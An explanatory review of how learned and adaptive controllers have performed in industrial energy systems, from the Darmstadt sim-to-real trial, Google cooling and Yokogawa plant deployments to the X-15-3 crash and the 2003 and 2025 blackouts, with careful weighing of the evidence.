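A controller trained in simulation often does worse on real equipment, because no simulator is accurate in every respect. This is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Most researchers who train controllers for industrial energy systems test them only in simulation, so measurements of the gap are rare. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial that measured the gap on a factory heating network in Darmstadt, Germany.

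### The Darmstadt heating network

The network heats machines and rooms in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a boiler produces only heat. One tank stores surplus heat, and a second, the buffer, sits between the heat sources and the users. The controller has to keep the water at the top of the buffer at 70 °C when the factory is producing, or 55 °C when only the building needs heat. It can also save money by running the heat and power units when electricity is expensive and storing the surplus heat.

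Every 180 seconds, the learned controller reads three temperatures in each tank, the demand for heat and electricity, the current energy prices and the state of each device. It then chooses one of three settings for each of four devices. The boiler and the heat-and-power units can be off or set to either of two target temperatures, and the storage tank can charge, discharge or stay idle. That makes 81 combinations, but the software blocks any that would stop a heat-and-power unit within three hours of starting it.

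The learned controller is supervisory. Simple local controllers still run the pumps and valves, and the factory's original rule-based controller is the fallback. The fallback takes over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves a set range (45 to 85 °C during production) and hands control back when the temperature returns. The water can be many degrees too cold and still be in that range, so the fallback prevents unsafe temperatures but not poor service.

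The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the network. They then compared it with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and over three days on the real network:

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real network, rules | Real network, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
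| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

A difference of one kelvin (K) is the same as one degree Celsius. Longer runs are better because frequent starts wear out the units.

In simulation, the learned controller was 18% cheaper than the rules and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real network it was about 4% more expensive, and its temperature shortfall was more than three times as large. Its only remaining advantage was just over 1% less CO₂.

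### What went wrong in Darmstadt

The researchers calibrated the simulator with measurements from the real network, and its totals over two test days were within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. But during calibration, several parameters ended up at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, which usually means the model lacks something or the measurements are wrong. Two-day totals are also a poor test of timing. A simulator can match total gas use and still deliver heat to the buffer ten minutes too early, and a controller trained on it would learn to start the boiler too late.

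The tanks are especially hard to model because hot water sits on top of cold in layers. Three sensors can't show exactly where the boundary is. Readings of 40, 40 and 70 °C from bottom to top could come from a tank whose hot layer fills a fifth of it or nearly half. A learned controller has to infer the stored heat from such readings, and it learns to do so from simulated layers rather than real ones.

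The controller also kept the storage tank in constant use, often switching between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit. This made the temperatures steadier but did not account for changes in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues attribute this behavior to the lack of forecasts, a reward that may have given too little weight to long-term savings, and a discount factor that made later rewards count for less. A day contains 480 steps of 180 seconds, so with a discount of 1% per step (an invented figure), a saving one day ahead would count for less than 1% of its value.

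Lademann and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulator, and ruling out the other explanations leads to the same conclusion. The controller's disregard for prices doesn't explain the gap, because it ignored prices in simulation too and still beat the rules there. The reward as a whole doesn't explain it either, because the learned controller earned a higher total reward than the rules in simulation but a lower one on the real network. The researchers warn, however, that total rewards from real runs with different starting conditions aren't strictly comparable.

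The size of the gap is uncertain because the test lasted only three days, too short to cover a full week's pattern of demand. The researchers could reproduce the same demand for both controllers, but they couldn't reset the tanks to the same temperatures. The cost difference of 0.3 cents is smaller than the 0.5-cent difference in the rule-based controller's own cost between simulation and reality, so the learned controller may not be more expensive. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, since the rule-based controller scored 1.1 K in both settings.

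The figures for average run length are the least reliable, because a unit that runs for about 11 hours at a time can complete only about six runs in three days. They suggest that the simulator was wrong in the other direction, since it predicted that the learned controller would start and stop its units far more often than the rules did.

Other groups can check these results because Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) released the experimental data in *Supplementary Material*, along with results for two other kinds of controller. Keeping such a controller in service would take continuing work, because heat sources lose efficiency, owners add equipment and tariffs change. After each significant change, engineers may have to correct the simulator and retrain the controller.

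### Cooling Google's data centres

The best-known industrial deployment began in 2016, when DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. They asked for a version that would act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes that version.

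Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and sends the data to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet the safety limits, and sends it back to the data centre.

Several safeguards act on this choice in sequence. The software first assigns a confidence level to each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks the best remaining action against limits that the data centre's operators have set. When the instruction arrives, the local control system checks it again against its own limits, and this check still works if the cloud software malfunctions.

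Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older rules take over. Software also monitors the plant and automatically switches from AI control to a neutral state if the AI violates a limit. Google made the handover gradual so that it doesn't jolt the equipment. The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, but Gamble and Gao offer no proof that the older rules can recover the plant from every state the AI might leave it in. Such a proof is less pressing for a data centre than for an aircraft because a data centre warms up over minutes.

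Google reported that when autonomous control began, the cooling plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and about 30% less nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to the extra data. They may be right, but the comparison is with the plant's own past, so it can't separate the effect of learning from the effects of changes in the equipment, weather or computing load.

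Google had confined the system to a narrow range of operating conditions, which reduced the energy savings, and planned to widen the range later. Each time it did so, the networks would be operating in conditions for which they had less data. The confidence filter is supposed to catch the resulting errors, but it only works if the networks' confidence falls in those conditions.

### Two buildings on alternate days

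*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial in much more detail and with a fairer comparison. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran a similar system at a cooling plant that serves several university buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's lingering effects wouldn't count in the other's results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller before the trial, so the saving compared with a typical plant might have been larger.

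The system learned from the plant's records instead of a simulator, which avoided a simulation-to-reality gap but caused a different problem. The rule-based controller had always reacted in the same way to the same conditions, and many settings had hardly changed in months. This is the same lack of excitation that lets an adaptive controller's estimates drift. Networks trained on these records often learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings. They predicted the past accurately but were no use for choosing a setting, a flaw that an ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal.

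Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one input at a time. For example, they raised or lowered a chiller's target temperature by 0.5 °F and checked whether the predicted change in energy use matched what engineers expected. They also favored data from days when the learned controller ran the equipment, because those days covered a wider variety of settings.

They trained several networks on the same data, each from a different random start, and used the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Every five minutes the software generated about 100,000 possible commands. It rejected any command for which

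$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u$$

Here $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction for some measurement, such as a water temperature, $\sigma$ is the spread between their predictions, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the filter is. Suppose the water must stay below 8 °C, and the networks predict a peak of 7.4 with a spread of 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$ the total is 7.8 and the command passes, but with $\alpha = 2$ it is 8.2 and the software rejects the command.

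From the remaining commands, the software usually chose one with low predicted energy use and little uncertainty. Occasionally it chose one for which the networks' predictions differed, in order to learn more. This conflict between controlling a system well and learning about it is Feldbaum's dilemma from 1960, and the constraints made it tolerable to experiment in an occupied building. However, if all the networks learned from the same misleading data, their predictions can be wrong but close together, and the filter then treats them as reliable.

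Software could guarantee the plant's 59 limits on commands, because it checked each command before sending it. Compliance with the 24 limits on measurements depended on predictions and could not be guaranteed, but the learned controller met them most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. The limits were difficult to write down because building managers, who can usually tell when something is wrong, had never had to state every rule in advance. At times the combined rules left no permitted command. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system returns control to the conventional rules when it has no safe action.

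The buildings also changed during the trial. Dirt and mineral deposits make chillers less efficient over months, and a cleaning restores them at once. Temperature sensors drifted until somebody recalibrated them, and then the readings jumped. When only one chiller is running, its outlet sensor and the sensor in the shared pipe measure the temperature of nearly the same water, so the researchers could detect drift by comparing the two. They retrained the networks every day on all the data so far, which helped the controller adapt to these changes but also meant that a slightly different controller ran the equipment each day.

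The saving at one site grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest better models, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for savings as possible causes, but their data can't separate them. The same doubt applies to Google's rise from 12% to 30%. Luo and colleagues also found smaller savings on hot days with high demand, when the equipment runs near its capacity and the controller has fewer options. Three months at each site is too short to measure the saving over a whole year, and because the researchers alternated the controllers by day, they couldn't tell which one wore out the equipment faster.

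*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes these as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It does not count Google's earlier system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that system might be a predictive controller with learned models. Luo and colleagues, however, call their own algorithm similar to Google's. The label makes little difference for safety, because neural networks influence every command in both systems.

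### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, went further and let a learned controller set valves itself at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, owned by JSR and later by ENEOS Materials. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The column needs a steady liquid level and the right mixture of waste heat and steam, and a sudden shower can disturb both. Conventional controllers had not worked well enough, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

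Yokogawa (2022) describes how its engineers moved to direct control in stages. They built a simulation from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it by reinforcement learning. They then compared the controller's output with past records and checked what it would have done during past problems. After that, they ran it on live data while experienced operators judged its instructions and, according to a later account from the company, typed them into the control system themselves. This stage can reveal a gap between simulation and reality with little risk to the plant, because an operator can refuse a bad instruction before it reaches a valve.

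The controller then ran the two valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block dangerous operations, and its emergency shutdown equipment. Everything the column produced in that time met the required standard.

After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller remained stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. The company says that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control to hold the liquid level.

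The undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, also from Yokogawa, says the controller is still in everyday use. It keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like to narrow that to 2%. During the first 35 days, nervous operators called a colleague several times to ask if they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. They could have returned to ordinary control at any time. But an unfamiliar action that works well and one about to cause trouble may look the same to the person watching, which weakens human override as a safeguard. Lademann and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own controller's behavior.

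In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. In its case study, however, Yokogawa says that a new version with better stability started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the case study is right, the year of operation is evidence for the new version, and the first version ran the column for only 35 days. Either way, the controller seems to be a frozen model that engineers replace from time to time, and the staff say they can go back to the current model if its successor performs poorly.

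### Gas processing and a standard product

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas with amine, a liquid that absorbs these acid gases and releases them when steam heats it. Several learned controllers now run this process directly. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply.

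Yokogawa reports initial results of 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity and far fewer manual interventions, but the evaluation was still under way and it doesn't name the baseline. At Yokkaichi one controller handled two valves, while at Fadhili several learned components act on connected parts of one process, where each can disturb the others. Yokogawa says they are coordinated but does not explain how, so the announcement adds little to what is known about the problem of such interactions, which Kephart and Chess raised in 2003.

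A year later the company made the technique part of its main product line. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of its CENTUM control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. Plants can now buy a technique that required a special project at Yokkaichi, so future users may have less expert help. For a smaller controller with the same kind of learning, Yokogawa warns customers that training "does not guarantee the generation of the best control model", and that the result depends on the equipment and the data.

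Data quality may matter most where engineers have no physics-based simulator. An article in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes another way to prepare one of Yokogawa's controllers, which is to train it in a simulator fitted by deep learning to two years of the plant's records. This saves a great deal of modelling. But if the plant's old controller rarely varied its settings, the simulator could learn to ignore them, as the networks of Luo and colleagues did, and the new controller's actions would then have no effect in the simulator.

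### Advice in the control room

Many new control-room tools still rely on people to act. Honeywell released one for industrial plants in April 2026. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes how it combines a plant's past records with live data and uses language models to warn operators of trouble. In trials at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. Operators can ignore a false warning, but if false warnings were frequent, they would learn to ignore true ones too.

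Power grids are at a similar stage. ERCOT's tools advise its staff, PJM is still exploring, and 2026 research systems such as Grid-Mind produce studies or proposals for others to check. None of these operates grid equipment by itself. Learned controllers that switch lines or set batteries have done so in simulation.

Economic dispatch runs about as often as the cooling systems chose their settings, so a learned dispatcher would have as much time to compute and its operators as much time to object. Speed therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, and the consequences of a mistake probably matter more. The building managers could accept small violations of the limits, and a warm afternoon in one building doesn't spread to the next. A mistake on a grid can start a cascade, and switching back to the old controller doesn't help once that has happened.

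Trials are also harder to arrange on a power grid. Luo and colleagues ran two controllers on alternate days and compared them after three months. A grid operator who did this would be experimenting on every customer at once, and the rare failures that matter most might not occur during the trial. A small grid that can disconnect from the main one, like the microgrid Kamal and colleagues simulated, would be a more sensible place to start.

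### How far to trust the results

The five cases differ in what the researchers or companies used as a baseline:

| Site | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi | Manual control | 40% less steam for holding the level |
| Google data centres | The plant's own past | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
| Fadhili | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam |
| Two commercial sites | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy |
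| Darmstadt | Rules under the same demand | About 4% higher cost |

The benefit tends to be smaller where the comparison is stricter. This could be a coincidence, since the processes are very different, and replacing hand-operated valves may save more than replacing a well-tuned controller. Still, a learned controller that replaces a good conventional one is unlikely to save 30% or 40%.

All the successes come from companies that developed the controller, sell it or own the plant. A company has much more reason to announce a successful pilot than a failed one, so the published cases are probably better than the typical one. The effect can be large. Suppose 20 companies each test a controller that saves nothing, and weather and other chance factors give the measured savings a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 results will show a saving of about 9%. If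 only that company issues a press release, readers will see a clear success. The trial by Luo and colleagues is less prone to this bias because they report results from two sites, correct for weather and load, and describe their difficulties at length.

The one clearly disappointing result comes from a university. Lademann and colleagues wrote their paper to draw attention to unsolved problems, which gave them a reason to emphasize failure, just as manufacturers have a reason to emphasize savings. Results from a single research factory also can't show how often such controllers give disappointing results elsewhere.

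Savings are also much easier to measure than safety. Yokogawa reports no problems during nearly a year at Yokkaichi, but a clean record, like a run of passed tests, only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur randomly at a steady rate, the limit at 95% confidence is about three serious failures a year, or one every 12 days if only the first 35 days count. The true rate is probably far lower, and the interlocks would stop many failures from becoming accidents. The grounds for believing this are engineering judgement about the interlocks and the process, more than the length of the record.

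All five processes are slow, so they don't show how a learned controller would perform in something as fast as a governor. Water, metal and large volumes of liquid take minutes or hours to change temperature or level, and a controller that is a few minutes late, or wrong for one cycle, seldom does much harm before someone or something corrects it. In Darmstadt and in the cooling systems, conventional local controllers also turn each new target into pump and valve movements, and they can settle before the next target arrives. At Yokkaichi and Fadhili, learned controllers run the process directly, with the plant's safety systems as a backup.

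## Accident investigations

Accident investigators reconstruct failures from recordings, transcripts, physical evidence and simulations. Three accidents are closely relevant to sense-plan-act loops. In 1967, an adaptive controller contributed to the destruction of a research aircraft. In 2003, grid operators in Ohio were unaware of a growing failure because their alarm system gave no alarms. In 2025, automatic equipment with fixed rules played a large part in the blackout of Spain and Portugal.

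### How the X-15's controller chose its gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. NASA and the US Air Force flew three of them a total of 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Tail surfaces steered the aircraft in thick air but had almost no effect near the top of a high flight, where small rockets steered it instead. On two of the aircraft, the pilot selected a gain to suit the conditions. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that adjusted the gain automatically.

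NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the X-15's adaptive control system worked. A simple model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate for a given movement of the pilot's stick. The controller compared that rate with the actual one and moved the tail surfaces to reduce the difference. It raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size.

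In their reconstruction of the controller, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain as

$$y = |G_f(s)\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only oscillations near half a cycle per second, and $k_{set}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when $y$ is positive and rises when $y$ is negative.

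The loop found the limit on gain by itself, so engineers didn't have to calculate it or measure the density of the air. The Flight Research Center reports that across 65 flights the aircraft responded in nearly the same way wherever there was enough air to steer by.

The method depends on recognising an oscillation correctly. The system could mistake the pilot's commands or stray signals for one and lower the gain at a bad moment. Leaving the gain too high was more dangerous. The Flight Research Center found that the gain sometimes exceeded its critical value in flight, and that mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation then made the aircraft's motion diverge.

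A signal or part is saturated when it has reached its maximum. The tail surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. If the controller commands a swing of 10 degrees each way once a second, following it requires a peak speed of 63 degrees per second. At the speed limit, the surface swings only 6.5 degrees each way and reaches each peak about 0.14 seconds late. A larger command increases the delay. The speed limit therefore adds delay to the loop, which lowers the highest stable gain.

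Electrical saturation can also distort the signal used to set the gain. Once the measured signal reaches its ceiling, a worse oscillation does not increase the reading, so the gain falls no faster. If the gain falls too slowly, the oscillation sustains itself. Saturation is probably why the gain did not fall as it should have in the last seconds of X-15-3's 65th flight.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

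The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a set of slides by Barshi, Statler and Orr, members of a later NASA review.

| Time | Event | State of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The bomber releases the aircraft | All systems normal |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing | Electrical noise disturbs controls and instruments |
| 10:31:34 | The pilot, Michael Adams, switches his attitude display to a second mode | Malfunction lights are on |
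| 10:31:40 | He rocks the wings for an experiment | The aircraft banks too far and starts to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers | Automatic damping has dropped out in two directions |
| 10:33:05 | He takes manual control of the small rockets | The adaptive controller stays on |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends | The aircraft is already well off its heading |
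| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin | Neither pilot nor controller can hold the heading |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive | The air is getting thicker, so the gain needs to fall |
| 10:34:37 | The controller starts to oscillate | Tail surfaces swing to their limits at top speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft breaks up | – |

Adams died in the crash. The oscillation had lasted 17 seconds, and it prevented him from pulling out of the dive.

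### What caused the crash

Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the crash in simulation. They had no flight recordings, so they worked from an account based largely on radio transcripts. They modeled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and went into a spin. The adaptive gain also began to oscillate. They concluded that the MH-96 was not flexible enough to cope with such a large change. A modern adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof, withstood the same simulated fault.

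The simulation shows that, if the model is accurate, a fault of this kind would have been enough to crash an aircraft with this controller. It can't show that this is what happened, because the 80% figure is an assumption. The real aircraft also rocked its wings too far and recovered from the spin, while the simulated one did neither, and a simple automatic controller stood in for the pilot. Dydek and colleagues also say that every X-15 flight would have been safe with their controller. One simulated fault is weak evidence for that, especially as the real fault also affected the instruments. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and examines how the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

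NASA's own review put more weight on the factors surrounding the controller. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, tried to resolve the remaining questions about the aircraft's systems and the people involved. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and focused on failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments.

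In their slides, Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to managers who didn't require high-altitude tests of experimental equipment. The probe had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. Barshi and colleagues also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to warn the pilot, Adams. Ground controllers had erratic data from the aircraft and had heard Adams report malfunctions, yet one told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. One instrument on his main display served two purposes without showing which was active, and he appears to have responded to it as if it were in its usual mode.

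Barshi and colleagues list the adaptive controller only among the contributing factors. But they also conclude that its oscillation produced the loads that broke the aircraft, and that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the controller off when he took manual control. Both groups agree that the controller went unstable and differ mainly over how much to blame it for the accident. NASA's account of the order of events is better supported because it uses flight data. Its claim that an early abort would very likely have saved the aircraft is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

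*50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that Orr explained the oscillation with describing functions, an old technique that represents a saturating part by a gain and a delay that depend on the size of the oscillation. Orr thinks that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem, since it appears only for certain combinations of gain and oscillation size. NASA has continued to work on adaptive control. For its Space Launch System rocket, engineers added a simple adaptive adjustment to a fixed controller, and in 2013 they used an F/A-18 jet to test it on more than 100 simulated trajectories.

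### A silent alarm system in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. It began in the area of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from computer records, phone transcripts, interviews and simulations.

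In FirstEnergy's control room, meters measured the grid, software turned important changes into alarms, and human operators planned the response. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was supposed to check on the operators using its own state estimator.

| Time | Event | State of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | A line in a neighbouring area touches a tree and disconnects | MISO's state estimator lacks live data on the line, which helps to put it out of action |
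| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls | Meters still work, but no alarms reach the operators |
| 14:41 | The main server fails | The stalled program moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Screens slow down and automatic generation control stops |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree | Operators don't notice |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server | The alarm program is still stalled |
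| 15:32 | A second 345-kilovolt line touches a tree | Power shifts to the remaining lines |
| 15:41 | A third does the same | Lower-voltage lines start to overload |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff about the alarms | 88 minutes have passed since the last alarm |
| 16:05 | A fourth 345-kilovolt line disconnects | The failure begins to spread beyond Ohio |

The first three lines failed at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. The task force calculated that at 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the first line. After a failure, operators were supposed to prepare the grid for the next one within 30 minutes. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so working alarms might not have given them enough time to prepare for it. But an hour passed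 between the first failure and the fourth, and for most of that time the operators believed that the grid was in good order.

The alarm program, which was meant to warn operators of failed lines, had got stuck on a single alarm while new data piled up behind it. Nothing warned operators that the program had failed, so the absence of alarms looked like a sign that the lines were working. Charts driven by the same computers kept scrolling and showed the last valid reading as a flat line. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected, an operator dismissed the report because FirstEnergy's own system showed nothing.

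The backup server failed because the software moved the alarm program to it while the program was still stalled. Sha's rule that faults in the complex part of a system must not reach the simple fallback controller would have ruled out this arrangement.

FirstEnergy's computers kept sending valid measurements to MISO and neighbouring utilities. MISO received signals that breakers had opened on the first line, but its software didn't connect them with the loss of a line, and its staff didn't discover the failure until that evening. A learned planner might have done better than the operators if it had read the meters directly, but it would have made the same mistake if it had depended on the alarm program or the state estimator.

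The task force sorted the causes of the blackout into four groups: poor understanding of the area's weak voltage, operators' poor awareness of what was happening, untrimmed trees, and inadequate support from reliability organisations such as MISO. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations like "the alarm processor failed" and blames the decisions of people and organisations. That makes sense for assigning responsibility, but someone designing a control loop also needs the technical explanation, because people will keep making decisions like these.

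### Voltage in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 left more than 50 million people without power, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. These include oscillations, weak voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators, but no learned controller.

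Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long transmission lines supply more than they absorb when they carry little load.

The timeline draws on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the full 472-page report.

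| Time | Event | State of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | The grid oscillates at 0.63 hertz | Power electronics in southern Spain drive the oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | The grid oscillates at 0.2 hertz | Distant parts of Europe's grid swing against each other |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise | Large solar and wind plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW | Overvoltage protection acts |
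| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect 727 MW | Voltage rises further |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces begin to disconnect 928 MW | Voltage keeps rising |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Automatic systems disconnect customers |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France disconnect | Frequency is collapsing |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | The grid is dead |

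Operators controlled both oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting extra lines. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the Spanish operators connected 11 lines, which damped the oscillations but worsened the overvoltage. With less power spread over more lines, each line was more lightly loaded and supplied more reactive power. The voltage was still within its permitted range at that point, but with a smaller safety margin.

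Spanish rules required most solar and wind plants to run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. Suppose a solar farm produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, even if the voltage is already too high. Such a plant provides no feedback control of voltage. Several conventional plants were supposed to help control the voltage, but they often supplied or absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

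When a plant disconnected, the grid lost all the reactive power absorption that plant had provided. Voltage rose and pushed other plants past their limits. The three main disconnections were, in order, 355, 727 and 928 MW. The pattern resembles a loop whose gain is above its stability limit, except that the error grew in one direction instead of oscillating. Every device followed a fixed rule, and most of the rules protected the device's own equipment.

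Some of the devices disconnected too early. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's first report, puts the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer at 417.9 kilovolts when it disconnected. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts, and the stricter European range goes up to 420. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because the rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

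Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip, and had to reconnect them by hand. They had 79 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of synchronism. According to pv magazine, they also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the plants were providing.

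The emergency systems worked as designed, but they were designed for falling frequency. Disconnecting customers helps with that, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reports that Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid didn't officially qualify as a violation.

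In the panel's simulations, more reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. These results depend on the quality of the data, which the investigators had trouble getting from several Spanish companies. Early on, 208 MW of small wind and solar plants disconnected or cut their output, and the investigators never found out why some of them did. They inferred the behaviour of rooftop solar panels from two manufacturers' records.

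The panel recommends controlling shunt reactors automatically and having power plants respond to voltage. Both measures would add feedback where there was none, and would probably make a repeat much less likely. They would also put many more fast controllers on the same grid, each with a gain and a delay, and someone has to check that these controllers are stable together.

### What the record can say about learned controllers

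None of these grid investigations identifies a learned controller as a cause. Neither does ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), which describes a failure that began with a broken wire and an unexpected drop in generation. Three grid failures are a small sample, and they come from an industry that mostly uses learned components for forecasts and advice. Learned controllers are so rare that they could cause few accidents even if they were dangerous.

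In 2014, Dennehy and colleagues described the X-15-3 crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That is reassuring only if such vehicles have flown many times, which a count of accidents doesn't show.

The X-15 programme is unusual because we know both the number of fatal accidents and the number of flights. X-15-3, the aircraft with the adaptive controller, had one fatal accident in 65 flights (1.5%), but with so few flights the true risk could have been anywhere from 0.04% to 8%. The other two aircraft flew 134 times without a fatal accident. If all three had been equally dangerous, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that the programme's single fatal crash involved X-15-3. The comparison therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the adaptive controller made flying riskier.

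Accident investigations cover only the cases that ended badly. Before the 1967 X-15 crash, engineers knew that the aircraft's MH-96 adaptive controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and according to NASA they had considered this harmless. A report on the crash explains how the oscillation could destroy an aircraft, but learning how often it would do so requires examining the flights that landed safely as well.

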